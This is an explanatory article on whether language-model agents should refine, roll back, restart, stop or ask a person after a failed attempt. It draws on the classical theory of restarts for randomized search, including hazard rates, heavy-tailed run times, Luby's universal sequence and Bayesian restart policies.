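# When AI agents should restart rather than refine a failing attempt

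## What an agent can do after a failure

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by having a language model choose actions, carrying them out, and returning the results to the model. People use such agents to repair software, search the web and answer customers. Agents often fail, and a person or program must then choose between continuing the attempt and starting a new one. Computer scientists have studied the same choice for decades in randomized algorithms, where a program that searches partly by chance can sometimes finish sooner by abandoning a slow run and restarting. Their results may not carry over to language models, because a model that continues after a failure usually has its own failed work in its input, which has no counterpart in the classical theory.

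### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are ordinary programs that, for example, read a file or run a command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the text, and sends the longer text back. Each pass through the loop is a step, and the steps continue until the model produces a message with no tool request.

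Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Suppose instead that the agent concludes that the password comparison function is at fault and rewrites it. Two tests then pass, but one, about expired login sessions, still fails. The rewrite may need only one more line, or the diagnosis may have been wrong for that test and the fault may be in a file the agent hasn't opened.

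An attempt, or run, is one pass of an agent at a task, from a start state to success, failure or the end of its budget. The context is the text that the model reads before each output. It grows during the attempt because every file and command output is added to it, and its size has a limit. When a conversation nears that limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns users that a model's performance degrades as the context fills, which would be a reason to prefer a fresh context even if the old one contained no mistakes.

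The budget limits the total steps, tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), time or money that all attempts at a task may use. The checker determines whether an attempt has succeeded. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. The result can depend on what the checker examines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

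Restarting can help because two attempts at the same task rarely go the same way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it samples one at random, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but outputs still vary, mainly because servers process requests in batches, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so the rounding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) identifies the environment as another source of variation, since tool timing differs between runs. Small differences can grow, because an agent that opens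 a different file at step 3 has a different context at step 4.

### Six choices

With one test still failing, the coding agent (or the program or person in charge of it) has six options. They differ mainly in what the model reads next and in the state of the files it works on.

| Choice | What the model reads next | State of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | The whole attempt so far, with the failed test | As the attempt left them |
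| Return to an earlier state | The attempt up to a chosen point, perhaps with a note about what came after | As they stood at that point |
| Cold restart | The task alone | As at the start |
| Warm restart | The task, with access to selected products of the failed attempt | As at the start, unless the agent applies old edits |
| Stop | Nothing | Kept or thrown away |
| Ask a person | The attempt so far and the person's answer | As the attempt left them |

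The loop refines by default. The context already contains what the agent learned about the repository, and if the fix is one line short, refining takes the least work. But the context also contains the agent's argument for blaming the password function, and a model that sees a failed attempt may produce a similar one. This tendency is called anchoring.

An agent can return to an earlier state and keep the sound part of its attempt. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a recovery system that records a checkpoint of the context and the files each time the model makes a decision. Restoring the files without the context would leave the model reading about edits that no longer exist. The agent picks the checkpoint and writes itself a note, for instance that a certain hypothesis turned out to be false. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code takes a snapshot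 of each file before editing it, so a user can go back as well. Neither system can undo what an agent has already done to a remote database.

A cold restart carries nothing over from the old attempt, so the agent has to explore the repository again, though it may open the right file first this time. A warm restart tries to save some of that work, which means someone has to decide what to keep. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the new attempt gets the old code edits as an unverified patch, which the agent may inspect, apply or discard, but none of the reasoning behind them. Zhuang and colleagues also tried resetting the files and putting the experience of earlier attempts into the new context. In the login example, a patch would pass on the password rewrite that repaired two tests, whereas notes might pass on the belief that the password function caused all three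 failures.

There is no sharp line between refining and a warm restart. After compaction, an attempt still counts as the same attempt, but a summary has replaced its history. In that respect it resembles a new attempt that has received notes.

Stopping saves the rest of the budget for other tasks. *BAGEN* (2026), a paper on how well agents judge their own budgets, calls it a false abort when an agent stops an attempt that would have succeeded, and a false continue when it keeps running one that will fail. Asking a person makes sense when the agent is missing information. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests check only one location. A single question would be better there than more attempts. In ordinary use, the agent can already ask by making its final message a question to the user.

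### When a fresh start is worth more

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, reduce the choice between refining and a cold restart to a comparison of two probabilities. Let B be the total budget and t the part already spent. The continuation value V is the probability that the present attempt will succeed if it goes on with the remaining B − t. The restart value R(B − t) is the probability that a fresh attempt will succeed within that same remainder. The agent should restart when

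R(B − t) > V.

V and R start equal, because the current attempt is itself a fresh one with the whole budget ahead of it. As the budget shrinks, R can only fall or stay level, since a smaller budget never makes a fresh attempt more likely to succeed. V can rise or fall. Restarting therefore becomes right only once V has fallen by more than R.

Whether an agent should restart depends on how likely a fresh attempt is to succeed in the steps that remain, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the login agent has used 30 of its 100 steps and has a 0.20 chance of succeeding if it continues. If a fresh attempt has a 0.40 chance of success within 70 steps, the agent should restart, which doubles its chance of success. On a different task, suppose a fresh attempt has a 0.45 chance of success with all 100 steps but only a 0.10 chance within 70, because most successes need about 80 steps. Then R(70)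 is 0.10, and an agent with the same 0.20 chance should continue its current attempt. Had it stopped at step 15, the remaining 85 steps would have been enough for most of those successes. The agent therefore needs to know how long successful attempts take as well as how often they succeed.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to tokens. If an agent with a cap of 75,000 tokens abandons its attempt after 20,000, the replacement has 55,000 left. A replacement that would solve the task in 50,000 tokens counts as a success, bringing the total to 70,000. One that needs 60,000 reaches the cap before finishing and counts as a failure, even if its work up to then was good.

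The rule simplifies the situation in several ways. It puts no value on unused budget, so it cannot justify stopping. It also compares one continued attempt with one fresh attempt, while a real loop could restart again later, and an agent that is unsure of its prospects might do better to work five more steps and then decide. For a warm restart or a return to a checkpoint, that option's success probability replaces R, and it may be higher or lower than R. An agent also does not know V or R while it is working, so it has to rely on a substitute, such as a fixed step limit, a score from a monitoring model or its own assessment of its progress. Shen and colleagues allow for a safety margin by which R must exceed V before the agent restarts.

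### Counting attempts fairly

The usual measure of what repeated attempts can achieve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, three attempts give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

In practice p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into that formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The 2021 paper instead takes n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, and works out how often a random choice of k among them would contain only failures:

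pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and succeeds in three. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 35 of these contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, about 0.71.

The pass@k formula requires every attempt to be an independent draw from the model's output distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Cold restarts meet that condition, but refined attempts don't, because the model has read the previous failure, and neither do warm restarts. So pass@k describes what cold restarts could achieve but doesn't show what refining would do.

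An average success rate over many tasks is also not enough to predict whether retrying will help. An agent could succeed half the time on two benchmarks but benefit from retries on only one. If every task in the first has a success probability of 0.5, three attempts raise the score to 0.875. If the agent always solves half the tasks in the second and never solves the rest, the score stays at 0.5 however many attempts it makes. Distinguishing the two cases requires a within-task comparison, which means repeated attempts at the same task.

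One success in k attempts is enough if a reliable checker can pick out the successful attempt. A user without such a checker may care more about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding on all of three attempts.

Comparing pass@3 with the result of a single attempt also gives restarting up to three times the budget. A fair test would give the same total number of steps, say 100, to one long attempt and to all the short ones combined. The total should also include the calls used to decide whether to restart. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents that manage other agents, calls to the controlling model and calls to the workers both count against the shared budget.

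Even when restarting and continuing are given the same number of calls, they may use different amounts of tokens, time or computation. Step 95 of a long attempt has a far larger context than step 5 of a new one, so a comparison by steps understates the resources that continuing uses. Providers reduce the difference by reusing the computation for text that the model has already processed.

### How researchers estimate the two values

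R is the easier value to estimate. Researchers run an agent many times on the same task and count the attempts that succeed within each possible budget. Shen and colleagues use eight runs per task, which is enough to separate a hopeless task from an easy one but leaves each estimate coarse. These runs also show how attempt lengths vary. The gains from restarting depend on this variation and are largest when the lengths have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are not rare enough to ignore. The mathematics of restarts gives exact answers for independent attempts with a given distribution of lengths, but whether an agent's attempts have such a distribution must be tested empirically.

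V is harder to estimate, because a recorded attempt ends in one success or one failure and estimating a probability takes many outcomes. Shen and colleagues get them by restoring the files and context from a given step, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting the successes. This works only where they can restore that state exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues use no new runs. They replay a recorded attempt up to a chosen point, swap in another recorded attempt at the same task, and check whether it would have fitted into the remaining budget. Replay takes little enough compute to use on very large collections of runs, but it can only imitate cold restarts, because the agent in each replacement attempt never saw the attempt being replaced.

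To measure how a failed attempt affects the next one, researchers have to vary what the model sees. A controlled experiment can hold the task and budget fixed and change only whether the failed answer is in the context. This is the best way to isolate anchoring, but the tasks are usually much shorter than a real repair job. Live trials test a complete restart system on full-length tasks, including its monitor's false alarms, but they need a well-chosen control. In Wang and colleagues' trial, new attempts start with a fresh budget, so any advantage over agents left alone could come partly from the extra budget. Comparing them with the trial's second control, a cold restart after the same alarms, comes closer to showing how useful the old edits are.

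## Theory: when restarting shortens a random search

The classical theory of restarts covers programs that always reach an answer eventually but take a random amount of time to do so. If such a program runs many times on one fixed problem, its running times form its run-time distribution on that problem. All the runs must be on the same problem because a restart can't turn a hard problem into an easy one. Whether restarts help depends on the shape of this distribution, specifically on how a run's likely remaining time changes with the time it has already used.

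### Hazard rates and heavy tails

The hazard rate is the chance that a run finishes in the next moment, given that it hasn't finished yet. If T is the time a run takes and f is its probability density, then

h(t) = f(t) / P(T > t).

For a program that runs in discrete steps, the hazard at step t is the probability that it finishes at that step, given that it has not finished earlier.

The exponential distribution, with P(T > t) = e^(−λt), has a constant hazard λ. A run that has gone on for an hour has the same prospects as one that has just begun. The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k:

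P(T > t) = exp(−(t/a)^k).

When the shape parameter k is 1, the distribution is exponential. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, so the expected time remaining shrinks as a run ages. When k is below 1, the hazard falls. For a power law, P(T > t) is roughly C·t^(−α) for large t, and the hazard is about α/t, so it roughly halves each time the run's age doubles.

A run-time distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a very long run falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, Weibull distributions with k below 1, and the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of T follows a bell curve, all have heavy tails. Suppose 1 percent of runs last beyond 1,000 steps. Under a power law with α = 1, 0.1 percent last beyond 10,000, compared with about one run in 10^20 under an exponential distribution. A power law with α of 1 or less has no finite mean.

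Authors define "heavy-tailed" differently. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, reserve the term for power laws with α below 2. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) work with "long-tailed" distributions, in which, for any fixed extra time, a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to last that much longer. If the hazard converges to a limit, a distribution is long-tailed exactly when that limit is zero.

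### The restart condition

Suppose a program stops every unfinished run at a cutoff t and starts again with new random choices. Assume that a restart costs nothing, that the runs are independent, and that their number has no limit. Write p for P(T ≤ t), the chance that a run finishes in time, and M for the expected total time. The first run uses min(T, t). With probability 1 − p it fails, and the program is back where it started, with M still to go. Hence

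M = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − p)·M,

which gives

M = E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t).

A program that never restarts also spends min(T, t) on the first stretch. With probability 1 − p it then has some time left to run, on average r = E[T − t | T > t]. So

E[T] = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − p)·r.

Solving this for E[min(T, t)] and putting the result into the formula for M gives M = (E[T] − (1 − p)·r) / p. That is smaller than E[T] exactly when (1 − p)·E[T] < (1 − p)·r, or, as long as some runs do last beyond t,

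E[T] < E[T − t | T > t].

Restarting at t therefore shortens the search exactly when an unfinished run at t has more time left, on average, than a new run needs from the beginning. This condition comes from *Analysis and algorithms for restart* (van Moorsel and Wolter, 2004), which considers jobs such as downloading web pages and running randomized algorithms. It has the same form as the comparison of R with V for an agent, but it uses expected times instead of success probabilities and assumes no budget. If E[T] is infinite, restarting at any cutoff that some runs can meet shortens the search, because it makes M finite.

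For exponential run times the two sides are equal at every t, because the expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long the run has already lasted. Restarting therefore neither saves nor wastes time. If the hazard rises, the expected remaining time shrinks as the run goes on, and every cutoff that interrupts some of the runs increases the expected total time. Take a program that opens 100 boxes in random order to find the one that holds the answer. It needs 50.5 openings on average, and after 50 failures it needs only 25.5 more. If it restarts after every 50 failures and forgets which boxes were empty, the overall average rises to 75.5.

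With a falling hazard, the expected remaining time grows as a run continues. In a Weibull distribution with k = 0.5 and a mean of 100 steps, a run still going after 50 steps needs another 200 on average, and one still going after 200 steps needs another 300.

### A worked example

Suppose a run takes 10 steps with probability 0.5 and 1,000 steps otherwise. The mean is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 505 steps. With a cutoff at 10, each run takes 10 steps and half of them succeed, so the expected total is 10 / 0.5 = 20 steps. The condition for restarting also holds, because a run that is unfinished after step 10 has 990 steps left, while a new one takes 505 on average.

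The choice of cutoff matters a lot. With a cutoff of 9 steps, no run would ever finish. With a cutoff of 500, a run takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 500 = 255 steps, and the expected total is 510, slightly worse than without restarts. The break-even point is 495 steps, when a slow run has 505 left. Past that point, the program should let the run finish.

Restarts also make the total number of steps more predictable. Without them, half of all searches take 1,000 steps, whereas with a cutoff at 10 steps, only one search in 1,024 is unfinished after 100. Restarting does remove the fixed upper limit on the total, but the chance of exceeding 1,000 steps is 0.5^100.

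In practice, a restart usually adds steps of its own. If each run must begin with b steps of preparation, as when an agent rereads a repository, the totals become 2 × (b + 10) with restarts and b + 505 without. Restarting then takes fewer steps as long as b is below 485.

No run in this example takes longer than 1,000 steps, so the distribution has no heavy tail in the strict sense. Restarts are useful when there is a heavy tail, but also whenever a period in which runs often succeed is followed by a long one in which they rarely do.

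### Lorenz's criteria

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, turned the condition into a test that doesn't need a finite mean. When the mean is finite, the test amounts to asking whether some cutoff satisfies

E[min(T, t)] / E[T] < P(T ≤ t).

The left side is the share of the average run time that remains after cutting runs off at t, and the right side is the share of runs that still succeed. In the worked example, the cutoff at 10 keeps half the successes while reducing the average run time to 2 percent of its original value. Lorenz also derives a rule of thumb that restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean, because a cutoff at the median gives an expected total run time of at most twice the median. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so restarts can also help when it isn't met.

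Applied to the common distributions, these criteria give the following results.

| Run-time distribution | Hazard | Effect of restarts on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | None |
| Weibull, k below 1 | Falls | Shorter |
| Weibull, k above 1 | Rises | Longer at every cutoff |
| Uniform | Rises | Longer at every cutoff |
| Power law | Falls in the tail | Shorter with a suitable cutoff |
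| Lognormal | Rises, then falls | Shorter with a suitable cutoff |

The proportional gain from restarting depends on how much run times vary relative to their typical length. If every run took ten times as long, the best cutoff would also be ten times as long, and the proportional gain would stay the same. For a lognormal distribution, Lorenz finds that the gain is marginal until σ, the standard deviation of log T, reaches about 0.8. At σ = 0.7, a poorly chosen cutoff easily makes the search slower than it would be without restarts, and he advises against restarting when σ is low and known only from an estimate.

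Wörz and Lorenz later proved that, under mild conditions, every long-tailed runtime distribution has some cutoff at which restarting shortens the mean runtime. Their theorem doesn't give the cutoff's value or the size of the gain. Since users seldom know the distribution, many solvers follow a schedule of varying cutoffs, such as Luby's, instead of a fixed one.

### Backtracking search

The best-known evidence that real programs have such distributions comes from backtracking search. A backtracking program solves a puzzle by giving values to the puzzle's variables one at a time, using a rule of thumb, or heuristic, to pick the next variable. When the values chosen so far contradict each other, it undoes the latest choice and tries another. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) believed they were the first to find heavy-tailed distributions in a purely computational setting, which they reported in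 *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*.

Researchers had noticed that a few problems in a collection took far longer to solve than the rest, and had assumed they were exceptionally hard. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) made the program choose at random between variables that its heuristic scored as equal or nearly equal. Some runs then solved these problems quickly. When they ran the randomized program many times on a single problem, the run times had the same heavy tail as those across the collection. The difficulty had come from the combination of the problem and a particular order of choices.

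One test problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Gomes and colleagues ran the program 10,000 times on one 11-by-11 square with 30 percent of its cells filled in. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent hadn't finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetable, 80 percent of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5 percent hadn't finished after a million. The average over the Latin square runs kept changing as more runs were added, because an occasional run was long enough to shift it.

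Gomes and colleagues estimated α at between 0.10 and 0.67 for eight combinations of problem and solver. Any value below 1 implies an infinite mean. The actual mean must be finite, because a finite puzzle has a finite number of possibilities to try, and they accept that the power law must stop holding at some point. But it held over several orders of magnitude, and practical searches generally don't reach that point.

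The gains from restarts were large. On a 20-by-20 Latin square with a total allowance of 300 backtracks, about 70 percent of searches failed without restarts. With a restart after every 4 backtracks, about 0.01 percent failed. On a planning problem called logistics.d, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, the original non-random solver took 108 minutes. The randomized solver with restarts took 95 seconds on average. The 1998 paper gives the results for a range of cutoffs, shown here with costs counted in backtracks and rounded:

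| Cutoff | Share of runs that succeed | Mean total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 148,000 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,500 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,860 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,400 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,500 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 108,000 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 308,000 |

These figures agree well with the formula for M. At a cutoff of 16, almost every run uses its full allowance, so the expected total should be about 16 / 0.009, or roughly 1,800. Raising the cutoff from 16 to 250 makes each run about 15 times as long but only doubles its chance of success. More than 99 percent of runs fail at the best cutoff, so the program would look poor if judged by single runs.

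Most of the gain on logistics.d came from lucky short runs. A typical run took more than 100,000 backtracks, so the 108 minutes were not unusual, but about 2 percent of runs finished within 200. With restarts, the same solver also finished a circuit-design problem in 165 seconds, after its non-random version had failed to finish in 24 hours. A different solver with restarts took 1.4 hours to schedule a 16-team sports season, which its own non-random version had failed to do in a day. Gomes and colleagues had found near-optimal cutoffs for these problems by experiment, so the gain on a new problem is likely to be smaller.

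They also proved that restarting after a fixed cutoff c removes the heavy tail. A search that lasts longer than s must have failed in each of its first ⌊s/c⌋ runs (s/c rounded down). This happens with probability (1 − p)^⌊s/c⌋, where p > 0 is the chance that a run succeeds within the cutoff. That probability falls exponentially as s grows, whatever the distribution of a single run's length.

### How an early mistake traps a run

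Backtracking programs undo their most recent choices first. Gomes and colleagues suggest that in many puzzles, a few critical variables largely determine the rest. If the program sets those first and sets them well, the run is short. If it makes a bad choice early on and then turns to unimportant variables, it is searching a part of the tree that contains no solution, and it has to try an exponential number of combinations of those variables before it returns to the bad choice.

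Such traps can produce a power law in search time. Suppose the chance that a fruitless subtree is more than d levels deep is e^(−ad), and searching one of depth d takes e^(bd) steps. The search then takes more than x steps when the depth exceeds (ln x)/b, which has probability x^(−a/b). This is a power law with α = a/b, and it arises because deeper traps are exponentially rarer but take exponentially longer to search. If each extra level makes a trap half as likely and four times as large, α is 0.5.

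Montanari and Zecchina, in *Boosting search by rare events*, explained this similarly using methods from statistical physics. They studied a program that tries to mark a limited number of nodes in a random network so that every edge touches a marked node. As the program decides which nodes to mark, the remaining problem can become unsolvable, and the program may then need exponentially many steps to correct its early mistakes. A small fraction of runs avoid this, and frequent restarts give the program many chances to get one of those runs.

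Jia and Moore, in *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, studied programs that assign one of three colours to each node of a random network so that no two linked nodes match. They proved that for networks with an average of between 1 and about 3.85 links per node, the programs have a positive chance of finishing without backtracking, but also a positive chance of needing a number of backtracks that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

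The proof shows that early choices can trap the program by leaving only red and green available for three mutually linked nodes, which need three different colours. The program then keeps recolouring other parts of the network and fails at the same triangle every time. Because these failures share one cause, continuing doesn't give the program an independent chance of success, whereas restarting does. The theorem averages over random networks as well as random choices, so it doesn't describe the run-time distribution on one fixed network. The exact power law remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

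An agent that blames the wrong function in its first few steps may be in a similar position. But the agent doesn't have to undo its choices in reverse order, and can drop its first diagnosis as soon as a test result suggests a different cause. Whether agents do this often enough to recover from early mistakes is an empirical question.

### Searches that gain little or lose

Heavy tails depend on the solver as well as the problem. Gomes and colleagues found none on unsolvable puzzles, where the program has to rule out every possibility and so can't finish early by luck. They also found none on logistics.d when they replaced backtracking with local search, which starts from a complete guess and changes one value at a time. A solver that used its failures to decide how far to backtrack had a lighter tail than a simpler one (α of 0.67 against 0.36). A solver with stronger logical deduction had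 no heavy tail on small Latin squares but did have one on larger squares. On a block-stacking problem with no heavy tail, randomization and restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) measured how much restarts could speed up probSAT, a good local search program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They ran it 300 times on each of 1,632 random formulas. A Weibull distribution fitted about 94 percent of the run-time distributions. Restarting at the best cutoff for each formula, chosen afterwards from the same runs, gave an average speedup of only 1.39 times. When a machine-learning system predicted the cutoff for formulas it hadn't seen, the speedup fell to 1.06 times.

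Restarts can also make a search worse. In *Counting-Based Search*, Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini (2012) tested four backtracking heuristics on eight kinds of problem, with and without restarts, and counted how many instances each version solved within 20 minutes. They tuned the restart schedule separately for each kind of problem and heuristic. Restarts greatly helped two of the heuristics on a staff-rostering problem but hurt all four on Market Split, which involves assigning 0 or 1 to each variable so that several weighted sums exactly equal given targets. Market Split is very hard even with 30 to 50 variables. Results on the other problems were mixed and depended on the heuristic.

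Two of the four heuristics keep information about the problem when they restart, so their runs aren't independent and the restart condition doesn't strictly apply to them. The other two keep nothing, and restarts hurt them on Market Split as well. This is probably because Market Split resembles the search through 100 boxes. If no early choice makes a quick success much more likely, a run makes progress mainly by ruling out possibilities, and a restart discards that progress.

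## Theory: restart schedules and what they assume

Restarting a search requires choosing cutoffs, and a bad choice can prevent the search from ever finishing, as a slightly shorter cutoff would have done in the example with runs of 10 or 1,000 steps. A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomized program whose answer is always correct but whose running time is random. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman, 1993) derives good cutoffs for such programs, both when the run-time distribution is known and when nothing is known about it.

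### One cutoff for a known distribution

Luby and colleagues proved that when the distribution of a program's running time is known, the best schedule uses the same cutoff for every run. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) give a short proof in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*. A failed run gives no new information about later runs, because the distribution was already known and each run makes new random choices. The lowest achievable expected time remaining is therefore the same after a failure as it was at the start, so whichever cutoff was best for the first run is best for every later one. This is the cutoff that minimizes the expected total time when every run uses it.

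### The universal sequence

A program that doesn't know its distribution can use a sequence of cutoffs that Luby and colleagues designed to work for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

To extend the sequence, one writes down everything so far a second time and adds a number twice as large as the largest so far. The cutoff of run i is

t_i = 2^(k−1) if i = 2^k − 1,

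t_i = t_(i − 2^(k−1) + 1) if 2^(k−1) ≤ i < 2^k − 1.

Run 7, for example, is run 2³ − 1, so its cutoff is 2² = 4. Run 5 falls between runs 4 and 7, so k is 3 and run 5 has the same cutoff as run 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. That cutoff is 1. In practice, programmers multiply each cutoff by a unit, such as 10 steps or 100 backtracks.

With this sequence, the expected total is at most a constant times O·log O, where O is again the lowest expected total, now measured in units. This is because the program divides its time almost equally among the different run lengths. The first 15 runs are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time. Suppose the best cutoff is Δ and a run finishes within it with probability p. The program then needs about 1/p runs of that length, which take about Δ/p units. Meanwhile, it spends a similar amount of time on each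 of the other lengths in use. There are about log₂(Δ/p) of these, so the total is about (Δ/p)·log₂(Δ/p).

No other universal schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose we know only that O is 8. A run might have a 1/8 chance of finishing in 1 unit, a 1/4 chance in 2 units or a 1/2 chance in 4 units, or it might always finish in 8. To cover all these cases, a schedule needs about eight runs of length 1 or more, four of length 2 or more, two of length 4 or more, and one of length 8. In general, its k-th longest run must last about O/k units, so the total length is about O·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/O), or roughly O·ln O.

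With a unit of 10 steps, the sequence solves the 10-or-1,000-step example in about 22 steps on average, against the optimal 20. Half of all searches finish in the first run and three quarters by the second, so the longer runs hardly matter. But this unit equals the best cutoff. With a unit of 1 step, the program spends 64 steps on runs that are too short before it starts one that can succeed, and the expected total is about 137 steps. With a unit of 500, the expected total is about 509 steps, slightly more than without restarts. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) reports that in practice the sequence can be slower than the best fixed cutoff by a factor of 100 or more once the constants are included.

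### Geometric schedules and parallel runs

Walsh's *Search in a Small World* introduced a simpler schedule in 1999, in which each cutoff is a fixed multiple r of the one before (1, r, r², and so on). This schedule reaches long cutoffs sooner than the universal sequence, which helps if short runs never succeed. The table gives the expected totals for the 10-or-1,000-step example.

| Schedule | Expected steps |
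|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 10 | 20 |
| Geometric from 10, r = 1.1 | 21 |
| Universal, unit of 10 | 22 |
| Geometric from 10, r = 2 | 49 |
| Universal, unit of 1 | 137 |
| No restarts | 505 |
| Universal, unit of 500 | 509 |

Wu and van Beek proved in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search* that the geometric schedule has no worst-case guarantee. Suppose the slow runs in the example never finish. With r = 2, each run has twice the cutoff of the one before, but the program is half as likely to need it. Every run therefore adds 5 steps to the expected total, which is infinite. The fixed cutoff still needs 20 steps, and the universal sequence about 22. To keep the expected total finite in such cases, r·(1 − p) must be below 1, where p is the chance of a short run. If only one run in 100 is short, r must be below about 1.01.

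A program with several processors can also start many runs at once and stop when the first one finishes. With five parallel runs in the original example, at least one takes 10 steps with probability 31/32. The search then lasts 41 steps on average, but the five runs together use about 205. Parallel runs without cutoffs therefore save time but increase total work. They also give no worst-case guarantee, because all of them may be slow. Ashur and Har-Peled recount a result by Luby and Ertel that running the universal sequence separately on each processor is theoretically optimal.

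In theory, pausing a run instead of ending it gains little. Ashur and Har-Peled state that a program that only stops and restarts runs can match any scheme for pausing and resuming them, up to a constant factor.

### When a failure is evidence about the problem

The proof for the fixed cutoff assumes that the program learns nothing from a failure. Kautz and colleagues show that the best policy can change when this assumption fails. Suppose half of all recorded runs took 10 steps and half took 100. If every run on every problem has an equal chance of either, the program should restart after 10 steps. But the record would look the same if half of the problems always took 10 steps and the other half always took 100. The best fixed policy would then be never to restart, since any cutoff below 100 would leave half of the problems unsolved. As with average success rates, telling the two cases apart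 requires repeated runs on the same problem.

Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002), in *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs*, showed how to compute the best schedule when the program knows which kinds of problem exist but not which kind it has been given. Let d_i be the probability that the problem is of kind i, and q_i(t) the chance that a run on such a problem finishes within t steps. After a run fails at cutoff t, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

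d_i′ = d_i·(1 − q_i(t)) / Σ_j d_j·(1 − q_j(t)).

The lowest expected remaining time E* depends only on these probabilities:

E*(d) = min over t of { R(d, t) + P(failure | d, t)·E*(d′) },

where R(d, t) is the expected length of the next run. Because d changes after every failure, the best cutoff can change too.

Suppose that on half of the problems each run takes 10 or 1,000 steps with equal probability, and that on the others every run takes 1,000. Let a be the chance that the current problem allows a quick run. It starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one run fails to finish in 10 steps, then to 1/5, 1/9 and so on. An unfinished run needs another 990 steps on any problem, whereas a new run without a cutoff takes 1,000 − 495a steps on average, so restarting is better as long as a is above about 0.02. The program should therefore restart after each of the first five failures, when a is at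 least 1/33, and let the sixth run continue to the end. This takes about 543 steps on average, compared with 753 without restarts. A fixed cutoff of 10 steps would never solve the problems on which every run takes 1,000.

Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, in *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies*, tested such schedules on real solvers. They grouped training problems by difficulty, computed a schedule in advance and applied it to 200 new problems. On logistics planning, the universal sequence took about 23,700 decisions per problem. The computed schedule took 13,200, or 8,800 when the program also used a prediction from each run's early behaviour. If the program had known each problem's own distribution, it would have needed 4,000. The best single cutoff for the pooled training runs left some test problems unsolved however long the program ran. Wu and van Beek object that the computed schedules carry the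 same risk, because a new problem may be harder than any in the training set.

Wu and van Beek measured the harm from pooling on 5,450 hard scheduling problems from compilers, which order a program's instructions so the processor finishes them quickly. They recorded 1,000 runs per problem at three levels of logical deduction and calculated how many problems would remain unsolved after 10 minutes.

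| Schedule | Little deduction | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff for each problem | 119 | 26 | 84 |
| One cutoff learned from pooled runs | 233 | 637 | 2,056 |
| No restarts | 193 | 34 | 85 |
| Universal, default settings | 124 | 38 | 187 |
| Universal, tuned | 125 | 28 | 85 |
| Geometric, default settings | 141 | 35 | 166 |
| Geometric, tuned | 140 | 28 | 85 |

The pooled cutoff did worse than no restarts at every level of deduction, because it was too short for the harder problems. At the highest level, even using the best cutoff for each problem solved only about one more problem than never restarting.

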